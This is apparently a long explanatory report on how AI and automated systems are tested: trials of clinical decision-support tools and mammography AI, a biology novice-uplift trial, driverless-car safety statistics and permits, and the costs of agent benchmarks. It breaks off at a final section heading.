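Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the staff's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards. The later reviewers had major concerns about only 2.5% of the advice, and at that rate the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 8%.

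Supervision may also weaken over time. Tortus had a precision of 98.9% in real use. Participants in the MHRA's workshops expected people to check such reliable output less carefully, which would let more of the remaining errors through.

The last step is a randomised trial, as with drugs. Without randomisation, a comparison may partly reflect who chose to use the AI and on which patients. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German researchers found that radiologists using AI detected 17.6% more cancers per woman screened. The study covered more than 460,000 women, but the radiologists decided for themselves when to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups and may have missed some.

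### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of this double reading. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

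The leader of the trial had first tried AI on past records. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. In 19% of cases, the AI gave its highest score and correctly marked a place where radiologists who looked again could see at least faint signs of cancer. But the researchers couldn't tell from old images whether a busy radiologist would have acted on the mark.

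MASAI enrolled nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and assigned half of them to AI-supported reading. In a safety check on the first 80,033, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The AI therefore did not seem to be making them miss cancers. The researchers had to wait another two years for missed cancers to appear before they could measure the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers.

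The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI met that test, with the upper bound just below the limit of 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the interval also allows for no reduction, or for an increase of up to 18%. Even with this many women, there were only 175 interval cancers to compare.

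Other results also support using the AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused trouble, which is a good reason to judge screening by the interval cancers as well.

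Lund University names the trial's funders but doesn't give its total cost. The trial was probably cheap for its size because the women were already coming for mammograms. A trial with the same number of participants would have cost about $5.6 billion at $53,000 per person, the average for phase III drug trials.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version of AI Consult, which checks the notes automatically as the clinician works. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light comes with optional advice, and a red light comes with a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians. Korom and colleagues, several of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent physicians who graded the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer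 treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to grade the visits. Its grades showed 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the AI tool. AI graders could save a lot of money in trials like this, but here their grades favored the tool more than the physicians' grades did. Among patients whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

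A consortium that included PATH, a global health nonprofit, then ran a randomised trial with money from the Gates Foundation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns something from the AI in one visit will still know it in the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, and six Kenyan family physicians decided whether the treatment had failed, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms.

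Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Adjusting is reasonable, but Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease" in failures without mentioning that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

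The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That is about 15 times the planned 9,000, enough to detect an effect roughly a quarter as large. The researchers decided against extending the trial because of the effort and expense. Testing whether the model helped patients cost far more than the four cents per patient spent on running it.

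The evidence on safety has similar limits. Reviewers attributed none of the serious illnesses or deaths during the trial to the tool. With 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,600 for the rate of such harm. Penda's clinics see over a thousand patients a day, so a rate at that limit would mean four or five serious harms a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that.

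### When the model changes before the results arrive

When PATH announced the Kenyan trial in March 2025, Mateen hoped to prove that rigorous research could keep up with the technology industry (PATH, 2025). PATH expected results by the end of the year. The last patient enrolled in July 2025, but the paper came out in June 2026, after OpenAI had released several models stronger than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result is a "temporal benchmark" for one version. Most of the delay came after the patients had gone home, so quicker analysis and publication would have shortened it. There was less scope to speed up MASAI, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

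Results for an old model are still useful if there is a cheap way to compare it with the new one. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figure barely changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. So the new version is probably at least as good as the old one for choosing which mammograms need two readers, and finding this out didn't require a five-year wait. That conclusion assumes that radiologists respond to both versions in the same way, which old images can't test.

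A company that significantly changes an approved medical device may have to apply for approval again. In the US, the company can get permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the company can later make those changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

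These plans reduce paperwork and waiting, but their reliability depends on the tests they require. If a plan had required each new version of Epic's sepsis program to pass Epic's internal validation, every version could have passed. Plans also work best for changes a company can foresee, such as retraining on more images. Many medical products now run on a language model from another company, which may change the model for its own reasons.

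The MHRA has explored this problem in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where the agency and developers work out how existing rules apply to real products. For the second phase, which ended in 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applicants. One was an NHS tool that summarises a patient's hospital stay at discharge. Its developers drafted a plan for changing its instructions, reference data or underlying language model. They monitor how often the tool invents or omits information, and they reject any change that fails on the same measures. They found that switching language models could be a minor or major change, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in a similar way.

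UK rules had no formal place for such plans at the time. Draft regulations published in 2026 would allow them, except for the lowest-risk devices. The Airlock's third phase opened in October 2026 and will focus on monitoring products after release, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. The programme will get £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). If the third phase also takes seven products, that is about £170,000 a year each, before the developers' own costs. Only 11 developers took part in the first two phases, so the Airlock can help regulators write better rules but can test only a small fraction of the products that need it.

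### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

A model's test score is a poor guide to how much it helps the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or didn't take up the right suggestion.

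This gap also matters for biological weapons, because AI companies and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written questions about laboratory work, and they also help novices with biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to sense when something has gone wrong, which neither type of test measures.

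Nobody can safely run the obvious experiment, in which beginners try to make a dangerous virus with and without AI. Unlike a successful drug trial, which helps patients, a success here would give a beginner a dangerous virus and the knowledge to make more. Stopping the trial at the first success would be too late, and the people at risk from a leak would never have agreed to take part. In the formula n = 3H/r, H could be millions of deaths.

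Researchers use harmless tasks as a stand-in for dangerous ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try five tasks that draw on the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no help with the tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

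Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

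The trial was too small to rule out that AI made a difference. The researchers had chosen its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants were paid for more than 22,000 hours of attendance, and nine of them finished the core tasks. By the standard formula for trial size, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 650 people, more than four times as many as took part.

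The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit on these tasks unlikely, at least for these people and models, but it is harder to say what that means for the dangerous task. The trial left out some of the hardest parts, such as getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. If AI is little help with those, the trial could overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger, because participants had only eight weeks to work and four hours of training in using AI, and they weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined group could take a year, hire somebody with experience and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

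The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. A single person or group could cause a disaster, and they would probably have unusual skill or patience. A trial with 77 people in the AI group is unlikely to include someone whose combination of talent and persistence occurs once in 10,000 people. Recruiting more undergraduates would make the estimate of the average more precise, but even a very large trial might not include anyone like that.

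## Driverless cars: road miles, simulation and permits in stages

Companies can test a driverless car on the real task because one crash seldom harms more than a few people, whereas nobody can safely test whether AI helps a beginner make a dangerous virus. Testing cars is still difficult because the worst crashes are so rare. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, someone who drives 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, would need about 6,800 years to reach one death.

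### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their first estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to give about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

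That only shows that the cars are no worse than the average driver. To show that they are better, a tester has to compare two rates, and the number of miles depends on the gap between them:

n = λ₁ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

Here λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ₁ is the car's true rate. The first number in brackets sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than people, the test needs about 11 billion miles. At 5% fewer deaths it needs 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

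| What the test should show | Miles, judged by deaths | Miles, judged by injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people (no failures allowed) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7 years) |

The figures in years assume the same fleet of 100 cars. Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles than testing the death rate because injuries are about 70 times as common.

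In a test of 11 billion miles, cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would be involved in about 99 deaths before the tester could say with confidence that their rate was lower. People driving the same distance would be involved in about 124. Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for the shorter test. A safety driver paid $25 an hour and travelling at 25 miles an hour costs $1 a mile in wages, so 275 million miles would cost $275 million, which is less than many drugs cost to develop.

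Google's test fleet drove only 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving alone before releasing them, and recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), an essay also from RAND, argued that early release might save more lives overall because the cars would improve faster, but that a bad crash by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry.

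In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper on software reliability. Strigini agrees with RAND's conclusion, on the usual condition that neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test.

### The miles arrive

Google's project became Waymo, a separate company under the same parent, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, almost exactly RAND's minimum. Waymo (2026) gave a total of 220 million for the end of March, so about 50 million of those miles came in the last three months. The fleet now covers Google's total mileage from 2009 to 2015 every two or three days.

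RAND was right that nobody could drive this far before release. Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after release, with customers paying for many of them. That turned the test's largest expense into income, but it also made passengers and other road users part of a live trial.

The project took eleven years to reach its public launch in Phoenix. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2017, from court papers, that Google had spent $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015. Waymo then raised about $27 billion in four funding rounds between 2020 and early 2026. That funding is about ten times the best-known estimate of the cost of developing a new drug, but much of it goes on cars and depots, and Waymo has not published what it spends on testing.

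### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. These comparisons count every crash, whoever was at fault.

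An improvement this large is much easier to detect than the 20% in RAND's example, and with over a thousand injury crashes expected, chance is not a plausible explanation. Deaths are still harder to judge. Counts in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, suggest that human drivers in Waymo's first four cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. At that rate, they would be in about six over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one, the difference would be statistically significant. Two would fall just short, because cars no safer than human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths and doesn't report them separately.

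The human figure of 3.77 is not a simple count, and three decisions affect it a great deal.

Driverless-car companies have had to report very minor contacts to the federal road safety agency, while people often don't report crashes. Waymo therefore leaves scrapes out of its main comparison and raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

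Waymo also uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is fair because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. However, Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day with the available mileage data.

The last decision is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Across the US there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Using the 1.9 figure instead would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look about 75% worse.

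IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They then excluded events that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving, as well as two with no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

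| Injury crashes | Waymo, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction, all cities | 82% | 81% |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |
| Reduction, Phoenix | 71% | 81% |
| Reduction, Los Angeles | 65% | 77% |

The two human rates differ by a factor of 2.5, but the overall reductions are almost the same, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on Waymo's choices. The city figures are much less reliable. San Francisco is Waymo's best of these three cities by one method and its worst by the other, and the IIHS study had only 14 injury crashes across all its cities. In Austin, where Waymo had only two reportable crashes, its overall crash rate was 3% above the human one.

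Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people inside to hurt. This exaggerates how well the cars avoid injury crashes, but it can't explain most of the difference. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82% in Waymo's data, and airbags go off whether or not the Waymo has passengers. A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, sleepy or texting. Beating it shows that replacing today's drivers with Waymos would reduce injuries, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

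In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale". The study covers one company in a few warm cities. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash report by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow. They want the government to require mileage reports and standard descriptions of damage, which would cheaply make everyone's tests more useful.

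Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Each version has driven too few miles to assess separately, so the 82% is an average that includes versions since replaced. The figure covers only ordinary streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways to make a comparison there.

### Building a road in a computer

Road miles are little help in deciding whether to release a new software version, because engineers replace each version before it has had enough crashes to judge its safety. Companies therefore test each new version in simulation first.

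The simplest method is to run the new software on data that a car's cameras, lasers and radar have already recorded, and see what it would do. Like testing a medical AI on old hospital records, this is cheap and harms nobody, but the recorded traffic can't react to what the new software does. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind carries on as before and may drive straight through the braking car.

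Engineers get around this by converting the recording into an editable scene, with models of drivers and pedestrians that respond to what the car does. They can then make the cyclist faster or hide the pedestrian behind a van, and create thousands of variations of one difficult situation. The Atlantic reported in 2017 that Waymo had 25,000 virtual cars driving 8 million miles a day. At that pace, RAND's 11 billion miles would take less than four years.

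Altered recordings stay fairly close to what a car has already met. A newer approach uses a world model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and can generate new ones. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model. It produces matching camera and laser data for events that the fleet has rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. But nobody has real data to check such scenes against, so a car might pass a test because the generated elephant moves unrealistically.

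Most driving is uneventful, so simulating more ordinary miles is also wasteful. Testers therefore make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then correct the estimated crash rate to account for the change. This is importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on language models. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases. The true crash rate is then one in a million encounters, so a tester who samples ordinary traffic will need about 5 million encounters to see five crashes.

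Now let the simulator make the other car cut in half the time. A thousand encounters will contain about 500 dangerous cut-ins and five crashes. The cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as they should be, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

5 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

The tester gets the same estimate from 5,000 times fewer encounters.

Real traffic is harder, because a dangerous situation may need several drivers to make particular moves over many seconds, and there are an enormous number of combinations. Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), trained AI-controlled cars around the test vehicle to find those moves. These cars behave like ordinary traffic most of the time and make a hostile move only when it could matter. The researchers cut the uneventful stretches out of the driving data and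 joined up the critical moments, so that the AI learned only from those. The system records how unlikely each hostile move would be in real traffic and weights the results accordingly.

Researchers tested the method with a real car on two test tracks, where the car's software reacted to simulated traffic as if it were real. The method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times less driving than ordinary sampling to estimate the crash rate. Applied to RAND's 275 million miles, that would reduce the driving to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. One car could cover the lower figure in a week.

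This is probably the largest saving in any field covered so far, but it speeds up only the counting. The estimate is unbiased if real drivers behave like the model of ordinary traffic, which researchers build from recorded driving. An event with zero probability in the model will never occur in the simulator, however often it runs. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same worry about simulators in 2011.

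Simulation has also produced evidence about deaths, which road miles can't yet provide. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is a better test of the software, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver who started a crash usually removes its cause. Neither result can reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

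Two such crashes happened in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and a Waymo hit the pickup because its software misjudged where the pickup would go. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, so they made the same odd mistake.

Two years later, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and mostly did, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked the streets. Simulating one car at one dead light would not have revealed this problem. Testers would have had to think of simulating the whole fleet, its remote staff and a citywide blackout together.

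### California's permits

California handles the remaining uncertainty by letting companies onto the road in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. The first, which dates from 2014, requires a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. The second, available since 2018, allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat if the company keeps a remote link to the car and gives the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. The third allows deployment, or use by the public. Each permit covers stated roads and conditions, such as city streets below a certain speed. Companies must report collisions. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides when companies may carry passengers and charge fares.

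Waymo began testing under the first permit in 2014, while it was still part of Google, and got permission for driverless testing in 2018. It could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco from August 2023, nine years after it began testing. Arizona did not require these staged permits, which is one reason Waymo opened there first.

The stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, but they require much weaker statistical evidence. A drug has to beat a comparison group before the regulator approves it, whereas a car company mostly has to describe its own testing and certify that the car is safe. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about four police-reported crashes per million miles, a typical driver would have about an 82% chance of covering that distance without a crash. A car that crashed three times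 as often would still have a 54% chance. A requirement like this can screen out a terrible system but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

The stages are good at limiting harm while evidence accumulates. They start with a few cars on slow roads, and the DMV can take back one permission without cancelling the rest.

The first stage is less safe than it looks because it depends on the person behind the wheel. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing for months and sold the project in 2020.

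### The price of a failed live test

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, less than two months later, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

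The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change their software and cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

The crash alone does not account for that $10 billion. GM also blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition, and Cruise made things much worse by not telling regulators plainly that its car had dragged the woman. The company later admitted to filing a false report. Fines from two regulators and a criminal case came to about $2.1 million, but the delay cost far more. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by closing the service, so each year without passengers was costing it roughly that much. Teoh and colleagues also blame the loss of public confidence that followed the Cruise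 and Uber crashes.

Waymo's setback in 2026 was much cheaper. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and by autumn 2026 offered them in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo halted freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to change how they handle such zones. In November three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The DMV judged driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports, and banned it from 11 November.

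The order applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the second freeway halt of the year.

Waymo says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. That was partly luck, since there were workers and machinery in those zones. The permit system also helped, because the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo without shutting down a service that seems to be preventing injuries on ordinary streets. Waymo lost some fares and time, and its passengers had slower journeys, but its cars were still giving over half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less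 than humans* (2026). If the DMV had been unable to close only the freeways, it would have had to choose between tolerating the hazard and putting human drivers back on all those journeys.

The failures also show that a good record in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not prepare the cars for closed freeway lanes, which are common. The June recall did not solve the problem, and this became clear only after five more months of driving.

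The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. On freeways, the company is effectively back at the first stage. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that it will continue testing there with trained specialists in the cars. Simulation can produce thousands of construction zones in an afternoon, but the cars had presumably already passed simulated ones.

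## Agent benchmarks: the price of measuring the strongest models

Testing AI agents on software tasks has become too expensive for many university groups, and in 2026 the best-known measure of agents' abilities nearly ran out of tasks that were hard enough. These tests should still be easier to run than car tests, because the agent works in a sandbox, a failed run normally harms nobody, and the tester can start another run a minute later.

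Most such tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers compare models. Older benchmarks are static, meaning the model answers a question and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Agent benchmarks instead give the model a whole job, such as fixing a bug, which may take many steps and last for hours.

The cost grows faster than the number of steps, because at each step the model usually rereads everything that has happened so far. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments companies charge by. Over 50 steps the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 2.55 million. At the $15 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 4.1, this costs about $38, compared with three cents for a single question of 2,000 tokens. Companies often discount text the model has just read, which narrows the gap.

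Testers also have to choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The choice can matter as much as the model. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% and cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with another scored 42% and cost $171. To find the best a model can do, testers have to pay to run it with several scaffolds.

### What the bills come to

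The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI testing, collected these prices in April 2026 in a post on Hugging Face, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues built to compare agents under common conditions. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 a run, but the average hides enormous differences:

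| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning contests | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

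PaperBench is expensive because the agent has to write and run the code behind each paper from scratch. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, that cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A judge then has to check the work against 8,316 criteria. A small model did this for $66 per paper, while using o1 would have cost about $830, roughly twice as much as having the agent do the work.

All of these prices cover a single attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. On τ-bench, the customer service test that includes the airline tasks, an agent's score can drop from 60% on one attempt to 25% when a task counts only if the agent succeeds on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the eight-attempt score would be under 2%. So the agent succeeds reliably on some tasks and only some of the time on others, and a single attempt can't show which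 are which. With eight attempts at each task, running everything on HAL would cost about $320,000, and evaluating one agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000.

The tests also need checking. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks, and on two of HAL's benchmarks about 40% of runs hit an error in the test environment. HAL has stopped adding models while its staff work on reliability.

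These sums are small by the standards of other fields. HAL's $40,000 is less than the average cost of one patient in a phase III drug trial, and $320,000 is under 1% of the cost of training a leading model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. Developers can easily pay these testing costs, but university groups and journalists usually can't, so those best able to test the strongest models are mostly the companies that sell them.

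### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Researchers had already found a way to make static tests cheap. Stanford's HELM, a 2022 collection of such tests, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. A later team found that HELM could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another team cut MMLU, a set of 14,000 exam questions, to 100 questions and still estimated the full score to within about 2%.

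These cuts work because most questions do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. If every model gets a question right, or every model gets it wrong, the tester learns nothing about which is better. A pool of 14,000 questions still contains plenty that do distinguish them.

The best comparable method for agents keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts have passed. It makes the test 2 to 3.5 times cheaper while keeping the ranking. There are several reasons why the saving is so much smaller:

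- Agent benchmarks are short to begin with. Keeping one task in a hundred from a set of 45 would leave none.
- Luck plays a bigger part. A long run has many points at which it can go wrong, and tasks of middling difficulty are the ones where luck matters most, so testers can't cut many of them without adding noise.
- Every task that stays in is still long, and the tester pays for all of it.

Some benchmarks can't be shortened by any general method because the test consists of training a model. Assessing one new design on The Well, a set of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each.

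A shortened test preserves the ranking of models, which is enough for someone choosing which one to buy. But a safety tester wants to know how often the agent fails, and dropping the easy tasks removes the ones on which a failure would be most surprising. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, however well the questions are chosen. Those runs cost about $550 at HAL's average price and over $140,000 at PaperBench's price of roughly $475 a paper.

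### Measuring agents by people's time

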